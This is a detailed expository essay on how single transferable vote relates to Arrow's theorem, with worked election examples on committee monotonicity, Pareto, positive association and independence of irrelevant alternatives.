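The usual count stops when a candidate has more than half the votes, but it can go on. In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994), the mathematician Douglas Woodall describes single-seat STV without a quota, as a series of exclusions that continues until one candidate remains. The winner is the same, because a candidate with a majority never has the fewest votes. Reading the exclusions backwards gives a ranking. With the 100 voters counted earlier (44 acb, 29 bca and 27 cba), c goes out first and a second,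 so the ranking is b, a, c. A ranking made this way is always complete and transitive, so it is an ordering in Arrow's sense.

STV needs a separate rule for breaking ties. In one of Woodall's examples, scaled to 100 voters, 17 vote ab, 16 vote ac, 33 vote bac and 34 vote cb. Candidates a and b tie for last place with 33 votes each. If b is eliminated, a wins and the ranking is a, c, b. If a is eliminated, b and c tie with 50 votes each, and the ranking is either b, c, a or c, b, a. Arrow allows social ties, but no weak ordering represents exactly these three rankings. Any of the three candidates can finish first, so all three would have to tie, but a three-way tie would also allow b, a, c, which the count cannot produce. Officials have to settle ties in some fixed way, such as by a list of candidates drawn up by lot before the count. For any given list, single-seat STV is a social welfare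 function. The list favours some candidates over others, but none of Arrow's conditions requires equal treatment of candidates.

STV's rules do not require this ranking. We could instead elect b, strike b from the ballots and count again to find who comes second. Candidate c then beats a by 56 to 44, and the ranking is b, c, a. Both procedures produce orderings with the STV winner on top, so Arrow's theorem covers both.

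Arrow wanted a collective ordering so that a community could choose from whatever shortlist was available. STV's elimination order, read backward, is a collective ordering, but it does not always match what STV would choose from a shorter list. If b withdraws, for example, the backward order gives the seat to a, whereas a fresh STV count between a and c gives it to c.

### Several seats, one ranking of candidates

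A ranking of candidates would summarize STV's results well if, for every k, its top k candidates were the winners when there are k seats. No ranking does this for the 100 voters. STV elects b when there is one seat, so b would have to rank first, but it elects a and c when there are two seats, so b could not be in the top two.

A rule is committee monotonic if nobody who wins with k seats loses with k + 1 on the same ballots. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) proved that a rule has this property exactly when its winners are the top k of a single ranking, whatever k is. If there is such a ranking, an extra seat only adds the next candidate on it. Conversely, if each extra seat adds one candidate and removes nobody, we can rank the candidates by the number of seats at which they first win.

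If committees can tie, the definition must also require every winning committee of size k + 1 to contain a winning committee of size k. Otherwise a rule could meet the definition while electing {a} to one seat and declaring {a, b} and {b, c} tied for two, although {b, c} leaves out a.

Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* that, if we set ties aside, Arrow's social welfare functions correspond one-to-one with committee monotonic rules. STV is not committee monotonic, so no social welfare function on candidates can reproduce its results for every number of seats.

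The failure occurs in real elections. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) recounts the ballots from the Buckie ward of Moray in 2017, where four candidates stood for three seats. The last column of the table lists the winners in the order they were elected, then the losers in reverse order of exclusion.

| Seats | Quota | Winners | Order read off the count |
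|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,571 | McDonald | McDonald, Eagle, Warren, Cowie |
| 2 | 1,047 | Eagle, McDonald | Eagle, McDonald, Warren, Cowie |
| 3 (actual) | 786 | Eagle, Cowie, Warren | Eagle, Cowie, Warren, McDonald |

Eagle had 1,060 first preferences. With two seats, Eagle's surplus is only 13 votes. Cowie is eliminated, and the transfer of Cowie's votes puts McDonald ahead of Warren, by 849.50 to 830.26. With three seats, Eagle's surplus is 274 votes, and enough of them go to Cowie to secure a seat. Cowie then transfers only a surplus of about 40 votes. Fewer than nine of these reach McDonald, who finishes behind Warren by 710.27 to 734.36. McDonald would have been elected with one, two or four seats.

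Graham-Squire and McCune found the problem in only nine of 1,049 multi-seat Scottish elections. They add that voters might have ranked the candidates differently if the ward had had fewer seats, so we cannot be sure that McDonald would have won a single-seat contest.

For a fixed number of seats k, the order in the last column satisfies Arrow's definition. It is complete and transitive, every set of ballots produces one once a rule settles ties, and its top k names are the winners. But it is hard to say what the order measures. McDonald comes first, second or last on identical ballots, depending on the quota. In the two-seat count of the 100 ballots, the order is a, c, b. Candidate a ranks first because a reached the quota first, although 56 voters prefer c to a and a loses when there is only one seat. In Arrow's theory, ranking a above c means that society would take a if it had to choose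 between them, but an election that seats both does not make that choice.

### Condorcet committees

Majority comparisons are another way to get a ranking. A set of k candidates is a weak Condorcet committee if each member beats or ties with each outsider in a majority comparison. A rule is stable, or Condorcet-consistent, if it elects such a committee whenever one exists. Barberà and Coelho (2008), in *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names*, studied six procedures that institutions around the world use to draw up shortlists, and found that all six violate stability when voters do not act strategically.

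They also proved that no stable rule is committee monotonic. In the proof Grossi gives, the only weak Condorcet committees of one, two and three members are {a}, {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Six voters are enough to produce this, with the rankings abcde, abdec, abecd, cdeab, decab and ecdab. Everyone prefers a to b, both tie 3–3 with each of c, d and e, and c, d and e form a majority cycle. A stable rule therefore has to elect a and b when there are two seats and drop both when there are three.

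This conflict depends on tied majorities. Suppose there are no ties, and x belongs to a Condorcet committee but not to a larger one. The larger committee must then have a member y who is not in the smaller one, and x and y would each have to beat the other, which is impossible. So without ties, Condorcet committees always nest, and the one with k members is the top k names in Copeland's ranking by head-to-head wins. Exact ties are rare in a large electorate, so the theorem rules out less than it seems to. It also doesn't explain why STV fails, because STV is not stable even with one seat. In the 100-voter election, STV passes over c, who beats both a and b.

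### Is the failure a fault?

Woodall called the requirement that extra seats should never harm a candidate "plain wrong". He imagined 36 voters who rank a then d, 34 who rank b then d, and 30 who rank c then d. For a single seat, he argued, d should clearly win, since a majority prefers d to each of the others. For three seats, a, b and c should win, because each has more than a quarter of the first preferences. So d, the best single representative, ought to lose when there are three seats.

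Elkind and colleagues attribute a similar argument to Duncan Black. If voters and candidates lie on a line from left to right, the natural choice for one seat is a centrist. For two seats, a moderate from each side represents voters better than the centrist and one other candidate. Elkind and colleagues conclude that committee monotonicity is essential for choosing finalists in a competition but can hinder proportional representation.

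Others see the failure as a paradox. Graham-Squire and McCune ask how the best of four candidates can fail to be in the top two, though they acknowledge the dispute and do not regard such cases as a decisive argument against STV. The problem resembles one that the chief clerk of the United States census office noticed in 1880, when Alabama would have received 8 seats in a House of 299 members but only 7 in a House of 300. Aziz and colleagues point to uses where the number of winners is not known in advance. For example, a lecturer who lets students choose six topics by vote may have time for a seventh, and should not have to drop one of the six to fit it in.

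Woodall's argument is persuasive about his own example, but it does not support STV, because STV never elects d. Candidate d has no first preferences and is eliminated first. STV then elects a to one seat, a and b to two, and a, b and c to three, so on these ballots no winner loses their place when seats are added. Where STV does drop a winner, the pattern can be very different from the one Woodall and Black had in mind. The 100 voters' preferences fit the line a, c, b, with c in the centre. By Black's reasoning, c should win if there is one seat, and a and b if there are two. STV gives the single seat to b, at one end of the line, and elects c only when there are two seats.

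Proportionality doesn't require STV's choice here either. The usual standard is proportionality for solid coalitions. If more than ℓn/(k + 1) of n voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, in any order, then at least ℓ of those candidates must win, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. STV meets this standard. In the 100-voter election with one seat, the standard requires b or c to win, because 56 voters rank those two on top. With two seats, it requires a and one of b and c to win. Electing c when there is one seat, and a and c when there are two, would satisfy the standard and be committee monotonic.

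Aziz and colleagues proved that a nested choice of this kind is always possible when ballots contain no ties. With m candidates, their method uses STV to fill m − 1 seats, deletes the one loser from the ballots, uses STV again to fill m − 2 seats from those who remain, and so on. The committees nest because each contains only members of the previous one. The method also preserves proportionality. Suppose a group of voters deserves ℓ of the final k seats. While more than ℓ of its candidates remain, deleting one still leaves enough to fill those seats. Once exactly ℓ remain, the group ranks all of them above every other remaining candidate and is big enough to deserve ℓ seats in every later round, so STV elects them all each time.

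For the 100 voters, this method keeps a and c, then chooses c over a, giving the ranking c, a, b. The same researchers devised the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which adds one candidate at a time. It finds the set of candidates with the most supporters per seat, counting the seat about to be filled, and narrows that set in the same way until one candidate is left. For the first seat, the largest group is the 56 voters for {b, c}, and within that set b has 29 supporters to c's 27, so b wins. For the next seat, the 44 voters for a outweigh the 56 voters for {b, c}, who already have a seat and so count as 28. The ranking is b, a, c, the reverse of c, a, b. Both rankings are proportional for every number of seats, so proportionality does not determine a single collective ordering.

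A different standard of representation supports Woodall. With n voters and k seats, Brill and Peters's condition Rank-JR requires that, for any rank r, if at least n/k voters all place some common candidate in their top r, at least one of those voters has a top-r candidate elected. Suppose four groups of 25 voters each have a different favourite and all put d second. If there are two seats and d does not win one, at least two groups get neither their favourite nor d. Those 50 voters are half the electorate and all rank d second, so d must win. With four seats, 25 voters are enough, so each group's favourite must win and d must lose. Aziz and colleagues generalise this example to prove that no committee monotonic rule satisfies Rank-JR. STV does not satisfy it either, because it excludes d at once whatever the number of seats.

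Even a ranking that is committee monotonic and proportional does not work quite as Arrow's ordering should. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) describes an election in which 51% of voters rank p₁, p₂, p₃, … above q₁, q₂, q₃, …, while the other 49% put the q candidates first. The backward version of STV ranks the candidates p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂, and so on. It puts q₁ above p₂, although 51% of voters prefer p₂, because by that point the 49% are due a representative.

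Now suppose the rules allow only one winner from each pair: p₁ or q₁, p₂ or q₂, and so on. If we work down the ranking and elect every candidate the rules still allow, we elect all the p candidates, and nearly half the voters get no representative. The ranking is fair only when any combination of candidates can be elected, whereas Arrow's ordering was supposed to guide the choice whatever options were available.

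### Committees as the alternatives

Arrow required his alternatives to be mutually exclusive. Committees meet this requirement, but candidates for several seats do not, since more than one can win. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) accordingly defines a multi-winner rule as one that produces a weak ordering of all committees of a given size, and calls this the counterpart of a social welfare function.

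Four candidates for two seats make six possible committees, and ten candidates for four seats make 210. STV ballots rank only individual candidates, so we have to infer voters' preferences over committees, which requires an assumption about what voters want from a committee.

The weakest assumption is that a voter likes one committee at least as much as another if the two can be paired off, member by member, so that the voter likes each member of the first at least as much as their counterpart. Skowron and colleagues call the matching requirement on a rule committee dominance, and treat it as a form of the Pareto principle. For a voter with the ballot abcd, {a, b} then comes out best and {c, d} worst. But it doesn't settle whether the voter prefers {a, d}, with a favourite and a last choice, to {b, c}, with two middling candidates. Two common ways of filling the gap give each candidate Borda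 points, here 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Committee | Sum of both members | Best member only |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 5 | 3 |
| {a, c} | 4 | 3 |
| {a, d} | 3 | 3 |
| {b, c} | 3 | 2 |
| {b, d} | 2 | 2 |
| {c, d} | 1 | 1 |

The k-Borda rule sums the members' values. It assumes that each member's value to a voter does not depend on who else is elected, and that each step down the ballot lowers that value by the same amount. If a first place were worth 4 points, the voter would prefer {a, d} to {b, c} instead of being indifferent. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the best member. It assumes that one good representative is all a voter needs, so a voter who has a would not care whether b or d is also elected. Skowron and colleagues stress that members' values can depend on one another, for example when the aim is a diverse committee.

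The choice between these assumptions changes the result. If the 100 voters elect two people, k-Borda picks {a, c}, with 215 points against 212 for {b, c}, while Chamberlin–Courant picks {a, b}, with 173 against 171 for {a, c}. If voters rank committees by the sum, 56 of them put {b, c} first. STV elects {a, c} instead, because under a proportional rule a majority cannot choose every member.

Inferred preferences cover only some of the possible orderings of committees. Four candidates allow 24 rankings without ties, while six committees allow 720. But the preferences still vary enough for Arrow's argument to apply to some of the committees. A voter who ranks a last can put {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} in any order by reordering b, c and d, whether we use the sum or the best member. So if a rule ranks all the committees and satisfies weak Pareto and independence for committees, some voter must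 dictate the order of those three. As with Blau's Glutton, this voter need not dictate the rest of the ordering.

### When the theorem applies to STV

An STV count selects one winning committee and does not rank the others. We could complete the ranking by putting the winner on top and tying the rest, but the tie would violate weak Pareto if every voter preferred one losing committee to another. That violation would result from our way of completing the ranking, so it would not show a fault in the count.

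Arrow's theorem therefore applies literally to single-seat STV, once there is a rule for ties and the losers are ranked in reverse order of exclusion. In a multi-seat election, it applies literally to the rankings we can add to STV, such as the order of election for a fixed number of seats, the ranking from the backward version, or some ordering of committees. Each of these ranking methods must violate one of the conditions or have a dictator, but filling seats by STV doesn't require any of them.

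The ordinary multi-seat count returns only a set of winners, so Arrow's theorem applies to it by analogy. We have to restate each condition for sets of winners, and we cannot assume that the restated conditions still conflict. Arrow remarked in 1950 that proportional representation would not remove his difficulty. This is true of any scheme that ranks the alternatives, but it needs a separate proof for schemes that return only a set of winners.

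## Which of Arrow's conditions besides independence does STV meet?

Of Arrow's conditions other than independence, STV meets unrestricted domain, non-dictatorship and weak Pareto, apart from some problems involving ties and chance. It fails positive association, which was on Arrow's 1950 list.

### Unrestricted domain

STV can count any set of complete rankings without ties. While more candidates remain than there are seats to fill, some candidate either has a quota or has the fewest votes, so the count can always continue. The Droop quota prevents it from electing too many candidates.

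Arrow's condition requires more, because his orderings may contain ties. Of the 13 weak orderings of three candidates, six are strict. Another three have one favourite and a tie between the other two, which a voter can express by listing only the favourite. A blank paper expresses complete indifference. The remaining three put two candidates joint first, which an ordinary STV ballot cannot express.

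We can fill this gap by dividing such a ballot equally among the strict rankings that break its ties. A voter who ranks a and b joint first, above c, would count as half a voter for abc and half a voter for bac. Woodall discusses the same treatment for ballots that stop short, and calls it symmetric completion. With one seat, completing those ballots never changes the winner, because at each stage it adds the same amount to every remaining candidate's total.

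With several seats, splitting a ballot equally among the ways to complete its ranking can change who wins. In one of Woodall's examples, 180 voters fill two seats: 60 list only a, 60 list a then b, 14 list only b and 46 list only c. The quota is 60, so a wins with a surplus of 60. The rules of Robert Newland and Frank Britton, which the Electoral Reform Society has endorsed, pass the whole surplus to b, who wins the second seat. Meek's method lowers the quota to 48 and gives b 36 more votes, enough to beat c by 50 to 46. But if each ballot listing only a counts as half abc and half acb, b receives 45 votes of the surplus and c receives 15, so c wins by 61 to 59.

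David Hill, who helped to write a computer program for Meek's method, objected to symmetric completion with another example. Sixty voters fill two seats, and 40 of them vote ab, 2 ba, 12 cd and 6 dc, which elects a and b. Then a third seat is added, along with a candidate e and 180 voters who list only e. Symmetric completion spreads e's surplus of 120 equally over the other four candidates, and a and c win the other two seats. Hill called this nonsense, since the new voters had only wanted to put e into the extra seat. His objection is a good reason to prefer Meek's treatment of short ballots, but Arrow's condition gives no reason to choose between the two, since it requires only that every profile have a result.

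### Ties and random transfers

Ties for exclusion raise a different problem, because the profile may not determine which candidate is excluded. Woodall therefore defines an election rule as a procedure that assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Usually one outcome has probability 1. In the tied single-seat election described earlier (17 ab, 16 ac, 33 bac and 34 cb), a wins with probability ½, and b and c with probability ¼ each.

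With several seats the probabilities belong to whole committees. Woodall's example has 54 voters and two seats:

- 9 voters list only a, 9 only b, 10 only c and 10 only d.
- 4 vote ea and 4 vote eb.
- 6 vote fe, 1 votes fc and 1 votes fd.

Candidates e and f tie for last place with 8 votes each. If e is eliminated, a and b rise to 13 votes and take both seats. If f is eliminated, e rises to 14 and wins a seat, while c and d tie for the other. The committee {a, b} has probability ½, and {c, e} and {d, e} have ¼ each. Every candidate except f can win, but a never wins without b.

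Such a lottery is not a social welfare function, though the tie-breaking list described earlier restores a definite result.

Random transfers of surpluses matter more, because they can affect elections with no ties. Suppose 11 voters fill two seats with the ballots 4 abc, 3 acb, 2 bca and 2 cba. The quota is 4, so a has a surplus of 3. Under a fractional rule, b gets 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.71 of those votes and c gets 1.29, so b wins the second seat. If officials instead transfer three of a's seven ballots, chosen at random, b wins only if at least two of them are abc. That happens in 22 of the 35 possible draws, and in the other 13 c wins with the same ballots.

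In this election, Ireland's method of sorting the papers first would always send two to b and one to c, but the order of the papers can still affect later transfers. Tideman credits J. B. Gregory of Tasmania with creating, in about 1880, the first version of STV that removed chance except in true ties. Under his version, each voter had 100 votes, and when a candidate had a surplus, the same number of votes passed on from each voter in the group that produced it.

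Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, excludes rules that use random selection as an intrinsic feature. Under his definition, the share of profiles without a definite result must shrink to zero as the number of voters grows. Unless stated otherwise, the results below hold for STV with fractional transfers and a fixed way of breaking ties.

### Non-dictatorship

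No voter can be a dictator under STV because the count is anonymous. The result depends only on how many ballots of each kind there are, not on who cast them.

An anonymous rule for obtaining a collective ordering from the count has no dictator. Suppose voter d were a dictator, and let d rank x above y while another voter, e, ranks y above x. The collective ordering must then put x above y. If d and e exchange ballots, d ranks y above x, so the collective ordering must put y above x. But the ballots as a whole are the same as before, so an anonymous rule must give the same ordering, which is a contradiction.

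With several seats, we could call voter d a dictator if d's top k candidates always fill the k seats. The same exchange rules this out. No voter's favourite can even be sure of one seat, because by anonymity every voter's favourite would then always win a seat, which is impossible when k + 1 voters have different favourites.

The Irish count is not strictly anonymous, because the order of the papers can matter, but it still has no dictator when there are enough voters. If k candidates each have a quota of first preferences, they fill all k seats before any surplus is transferred. When the number of voters, n, is at least (k + 1)², k quotas come to at most n − 1 votes. For any voter d, the other voters can therefore fill every seat without electing d's favourite. In a five-seat constituency, 36 voters are enough.

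### Quota-sized groups and decisive groups

STV satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions, which means that ℓ whole quotas of voters who back the same candidates can secure ℓ seats. Tideman proves this for Hare's quota, and the same reasoning works for Droop's. The voters outside the group are too few to give more than k − ℓ candidates a quota. The group's ballots stay with its own candidates while any of them is still in the running. If fewer than ℓ of them have won and only one is still in the running, that candidate holds at least a quota of the group's votes, so the officials cannot exclude that candidate.

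A group of voters is guaranteed a seat only for each whole quota it has. In Tideman's example, 80 voters fill seven seats. Forty-one of them rank four Republicans above four Democrats, and the other 39 do the reverse. The Droop quota is 11. Three Republicans have exactly 11 first preferences each and win. The fourth has only 8 and is eliminated, so the four Democrats, with 10, 10, 10 and 9, win the other seats. The majority has more than four-eighths of the vote but fewer than four quotas of 11, and it wins only three seats. With Newland and Britton's quota of 80/8 = 10, the three Republicans each transfer one vote to the fourth, who also wins.

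Arrow's decisive groups have a different kind of power, because they can force x above y whatever the other voters want. Any two decisive groups must share a member, since otherwise one could force x above y while the other forced y above x.

Under STV with three seats and 100 voters, the quota is 26, so three separate groups of 26 can each elect their own favourite. Their demands do not conflict, because x and y can both win seats, whereas x and y cannot each rank above the other in a social ranking. A quota of voters can elect x but cannot keep y out if another quota wants y.

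With one seat the quota is a bare majority, so a majority can elect a candidate whom all its members rank first. It is not decisive in Arrow's sense, however, because its shared preference between two candidates may have no effect. In the earlier election with 44 acb, 29 bca and 27 cba ballots, 71 voters prefer c to b, but b wins. Woodall observes that STV considers a later preference only after electing or eliminating every candidate higher on the ballot. The 44 voters who put a first also prefer c to b, but a stays in until the end, so this preference never counts.

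### Weak Pareto

Suppose that every voter ranks x above y and there is one seat. Each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, so y has no votes while x remains. y can therefore outlast x only if x also has no votes and loses the tie-break. Even then y cannot win, because excluding a candidate who has no votes moves no ballots, so y still has none and is excluded before anyone who has votes.

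A tie can still make STV violate weak Pareto if candidates are ranked in reverse order of exclusion. If all voters rank z, x, y, then x and y tie on zero first preferences. If x is excluded first by lot, the ranking is z, y, x, although everyone prefers x to y. Woodall's lottery gives this ranking a probability of ½. Repeating the count after removing each winner, and ranking candidates in the order they win, avoids the problem. If everyone prefers x to y, then y cannot win any count in which x stands, so x always ranks above y and weak Pareto holds.

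With n voters and k seats, a natural version of the condition is that if every voter ranks x above y, y should not win a seat unless x does. Since y receives no votes while x is waiting for a seat, the condition can fail only if x loses a tie at zero and y then gets a seat because no other candidates are left. At that point, at most k − 1 candidates hold all n votes, with no surplus left to transfer, so n can be at most k − 1 quotas. With the Droop quota, this requires n ≤ (k² − 1)/2, or at most 12 voters for five seats. For example, suppose four voters fill three seats, with two voting zwxy and two voting wzxy. The quota is 2, z and w win without a surplus, and the last seat goes by lot to x or y. Meek's method removes this exception, because k − 1 candidates holding n/(k + 1) votes each cannot hold all n.

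The Pareto condition is harder to meet when the alternatives are committees. Suppose there are two seats, and 50 voters rank the candidates acdeb while 50 rank them bcdea. STV elects a and b immediately. If voters value a committee at the sum of its members' Borda points (4 for first place down to 0 for last), they all give {a, b} 4 points and {c, d} 5, so STV has chosen a committee that every voter ranks below another. If voters care only about their best representative, they all prefer {a, b} to {c, d}, by 4 points to 3, and STV does not violate the condition in this example.

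STV also meets Arrow's 1950 non-imposition condition. Any candidate can win a single seat by being first on every ballot, and any committee can win if its members split all the first preferences equally.

### Positive association

STV violates positive association, because raising a candidate on some ballots can make that candidate lose. In Woodall's example, 10 voters have the ballot ab, 8 have bca and 7 have ca, and there is one seat. Candidate c is eliminated first, and c's votes transfer to a, who wins. If two of the bca voters move a to the top and vote abc, b is eliminated first instead, b's votes transfer to c, and c beats a by 13 votes to 12.

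| Candidate | Before: first preferences | Before: final round | After: first preferences | After: final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 17, elected | 12 | 12 |
| b | 8 | 8 | 6 | out |
| c | 7 | out | 7 | 13, elected |

Before the change, c is eliminated first and all of c's votes transfer to a, who wins. The change moves two votes from b to a, so b is eliminated first instead of c. The six voters who still support b all rank c second, so their votes transfer to c, who beats a.

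The same example shows that STV fails positive association for any number of seats. Add k − 1 candidates, each with 13 voters who list nobody else. There are now 13k + 12 votes for k seats, so the Droop quota is 13. The added candidates all win without a surplus, and the last seat goes to a before the change and to c after it. Since there are no surpluses, transferring them differently would not help. Under Meek's method the quota settles at 12.5, and the winners are the same.

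Gallagher's *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections* (2013) works through a similar example that Doron and Kronick published in 1977. Of 17 voters, 6 rank the candidates ABC, 6 BCA and 5 CAB. C goes out and A beats B by 11 to 6. If two BCA voters move A to first place, B goes out instead and C beats A by 9 to 8. Doron and Kronick concluded that most people would find a rule that allows this "a rather absurd, even perverse, method of arriving at a social choice".

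Majority preferences form a cycle in both examples, but the failure can also occur without one. Gallagher describes 100 voters, of whom 39 support a centre-left candidate, 30 the centre-right and 31 the far right. The centre-right candidate is eliminated, those votes split evenly, and the centre-left wins by 54 to 46. If two far-right voters switch to the centre-left, the far-right candidate is eliminated instead, and the centre-right wins by 59 to 41. Gallagher presents this as a two-round election, but single-seat STV gives the same result with three candidates. The centre-right candidate would have beaten either rival head to head even before the switch, so the extra support for the centre-left leads to a result that we could well regard as better.

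Moving the winner up one place on a single ballot can make that candidate lose. In an 11-voter example from Tideman, 3 voters rank ABC, 4 BCA, 3 CAB and 1 CBA, and B wins. If the CBA voter moves B above C, A and C tie for last place. If C is then eliminated by lot, A beats B by 6 to 5.

Adding a ballot that puts x first is different from raising x on an existing ballot. With one seat, new ballots that put x first cannot hurt x, because they stay with x and leave every other candidate's total unchanged. With several seats, they can hurt x by raising the quota. Woodall gives a two-seat election with 30 ab, 90 ac, 59 bd, 51 cb and 70 d ballots. The quota is 100, and a's surplus of 20 gives 5 votes to b and 15 to c. b then trails c by 64 to 66, so b is eliminated and d wins the second seat. If 24 more people vote for d alone, the quota rises to 108 and a's surplus shrinks to 12. b then leads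 c by 62 to 60, so c is eliminated and b wins the second seat instead of d.

Single-seat STV cannot be changed to satisfy positive association without losing another of its properties. Under STV, adding a later preference to a ballot neither helps nor harms the candidates already on it. Woodall proved that a single-seat rule with this property cannot also satisfy positive association if it treats voters and candidates equally, depends only on the proportions of ballots, rarely ties, and always elects someone from any set of candidates that more than half the voters rank above all others. It is debatable whether keeping this property justifies failing positive association. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought it "quite unreasonable" to insist that later preferences make no difference to earlier ones. In 1997, Woodall called it a major unsolved problem whether any multi-seat rule could keep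 STV's important political features and be more monotonic.

Theorists disagree about how much it matters that a candidate can lose under STV by gaining support. William Riker called this "the worst possible sin an electoral system can commit", while David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks called it a "non-issue". One defence is that voters cannot exploit it, because they would need to know how everyone else had ranked the candidates. Gallagher replies that we would not accept a machine that randomly altered votes during the count, even if nobody could take advantage of it. That reply seems right, because the defence addresses only tactical voting, and a candidate who loses by gaining support has a grievance whether or not anyone planned it.

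The 1963 version of Arrow's theorem omits positive association because the proof does not need it. In 1950, Arrow had used the condition to help derive weak Pareto and to infer that if one person's preference prevails when the other person opposes it, it also prevails when the other person agrees or is indifferent. Later proofs use a third alternative to reach the second conclusion.

STV fails positive association, one of Arrow's 1950 conditions, so the 1950 version of his theorem doesn't settle whether STV also violates independence. The 1963 list omits positive association. With three or more candidates, a fixed tie-break and equal division of tied ballots, the ranking we get by repeatedly electing and removing a winner meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, so it must violate independence.

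## Why does STV violate independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Arrow's theorem implies that single-seat STV violates independence on some set of ballots, but it does not show which ballots or what goes wrong in the count. The theorem also covers only one of two conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and STV fails both.

### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's formal condition compares two sets of ballots over the same candidates, whereas the removal form deletes a losing candidate from a single set. Many authors use Arrow's name for the removal form. Darlington (2017), for instance, says that a system violates independence if the winner may change when a loser drops out and the votes are recounted, and cites Arrow's treatment of it. A similar condition in the theory of individual choice, which Amartya Sen called condition α, requires that an option chosen from a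 long menu also be chosen from any shorter menu that includes it. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate a violation in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) with a story credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner picks apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

For a rule that always picks one winner, the removal form is the more demanding condition. Suppose b wins one election and c wins another, although each voter ranks b and c in the same order in both. If the removal form holds, b and c remain the winners of their elections as all the other candidates are deleted one at a time. But the two sets of ballots are then identical, so the rule cannot give both results.

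Arrow's condition does not guarantee that removing a losing candidate leaves the winner unchanged. A club could follow Ann's ballot when three people stand and Bob's when two do. For any fixed list of candidates, one person's ballot decides the result, so Arrow's condition holds. But if Ann votes abc and Bob votes bca, a wins when all three stand, and b wins if c withdraws.

Under single-seat STV, each failure implies the other, provided that every voter ranks all the candidates. Suppose that deleting x changes the winner from b to c. If the voters instead move x to the bottom of their ballots, x gets no votes and does not affect the count, so c still wins. The winner has changed from b to c, although no voter has changed their order of b and c.

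Like Hansson, Paramesh Ray in 1973 and Kotaro Suzumura in 1983 charged that Arrow had confused his own condition with one about shorter lists of candidates. The story of the dead candidate makes that charge understandable. Holliday and Pacuit trace the problem to two ways of choosing among the survivors. We can keep the original collective ranking and take the highest survivor, or we can strike out the dead candidate's name and apply the rule again. Arrow defined only the first procedure, but his club election example uses the second. On the original totals, x still leads z after y is removed, and the two tie only when the club recounts without y.

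The two procedures always give the same result only if the rule meets a stronger condition: the collective order of x and y must depend only on the voters' orders of x and y, even when the list of candidates changes. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that Arrow may have had this condition in mind. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended him in a similar way in 1991, arguing that he was relying on a further requirement that he could not state because his framework had only one fixed list of alternatives.

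The wording of the 1950 paper supports this defence. Arrow began by asking that a choice be independent of "the very existence of alternatives outside the given set", which concerns adding or removing alternatives. A page later he noted that his formal Conditions 2 and 3 "suppose a fixed set of alternatives". He seems to have wanted both kinds of independence but to have formalised only one.

### The violation with one seat

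The 100 ballots from the first worked count (44 acb, 29 bca and 27 cba) are enough to show the violation. STV elects b from them, so any collective ranking with the STV winner on top puts b above c.

Now suppose the 44 voters who put a first move a to the bottom and vote cba. Candidate c then has 71 first preferences and wins at once, so any such ranking now puts c above b. Yet every voter orders b and c as before, with 71 preferring c and 29 preferring b. The violation does not depend on how we rank the losers or break ties, because b wins the original election and c wins the new one, and neither count has a tie.

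Three of the 44 voters can produce the same effect by swapping a and c to vote cab. First preferences are then 41 for a, 29 for b and 30 for c. Candidate b is eliminated, all 29 of those ballots transfer to c, and c beats a by 59 to 41.

The violation occurs because the 44 ballots count for candidate a until the end, so STV never uses their preference for c over b. Without candidate a, the same ballots count for c from the start. Candidate a loses either way, but its presence determines whether b or c wins, so a is a spoiler.

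In a single-seat count, the first candidate excluded cannot be a spoiler. Each of their ballots moves to its next choice, so the count continues with exactly the ballots it would have had if the candidate had never stood. The same is true of the first two or three candidates excluded, if we remove them together. A spoiler has to stay in the count long enough to keep ballots from their next choices while someone else is excluded.

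With three candidates, only the runner-up can be a spoiler. Removing the runner-up leaves the winner facing the third-placed candidate, so the result changes exactly when the third-placed candidate would win that contest. In the 100-voter election, c would beat b by 71 to 29.

### The violation with several seats

We can extend the example to two seats by adding a candidate w and 51 voters who rank w first, then a, b and c. The original 100 voters rank w last.

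| Voters | Original ballots | After 44 voters move a to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | a c b w | c b w a |
| 29 | b c a w | b c a w |
| 27 | c b a w | c b a w |
| 51 | w a b c | w a b c |
| Elected | w and b | w and c |

There are 151 votes, so the Droop quota is ⌊151/3⌋ + 1 = 51. On the original ballots, w is elected with exactly the quota, leaving no surplus to transfer. The other seat is decided as in the single-seat election: c drops out with 27 votes, and b reaches 56 and wins. After the change, c has 71 first preferences and w has 51, so both win immediately. Deleting a from the original ballots also elects w and c.

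Meek's method has a slightly lower quota, 50⅓, so two-thirds of a vote transfers from w to a, but the winners are the same.

STV violates the condition whether the alternatives are candidates or committees. If they are candidates, any ranking of the four that puts the two winners on top must place b above c before the change and c above b after it. If they are committees, a voter comparing {w, b} with {w, c} need only compare b with c. No voter has changed that comparison, yet STV switches from {w, b} to {w, c}.

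We can extend the example to any number of seats. For k seats, we add k − 1 candidates like w, each with 51 supporters who rank a, b and c next. The total is 51k + 49 votes, and the Droop quota is 51 for every k. Each added candidate wins with no surplus, and a, b and c contest the last seat as before.

### Surpluses and the quota

With one seat, a losing candidate can affect the result only by changing the order of elimination. With several seats, a loser can also change the size or timing of a surplus, or the quota itself.

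Let 99 voters fill two seats, with a quota of 34:

- 40 vote wzyx.
- 10 vote xwyz.
- 24 vote yzwx.
- 25 vote zywx.

Candidate w wins a seat with 40 votes, and the surplus of 6 transfers to z, who then has 31. Candidate x has the fewest votes, 10, and is eliminated. Those ten ballots name w next, but w already has a seat, so they pass to y at full value. That gives y 34 votes and the second seat.

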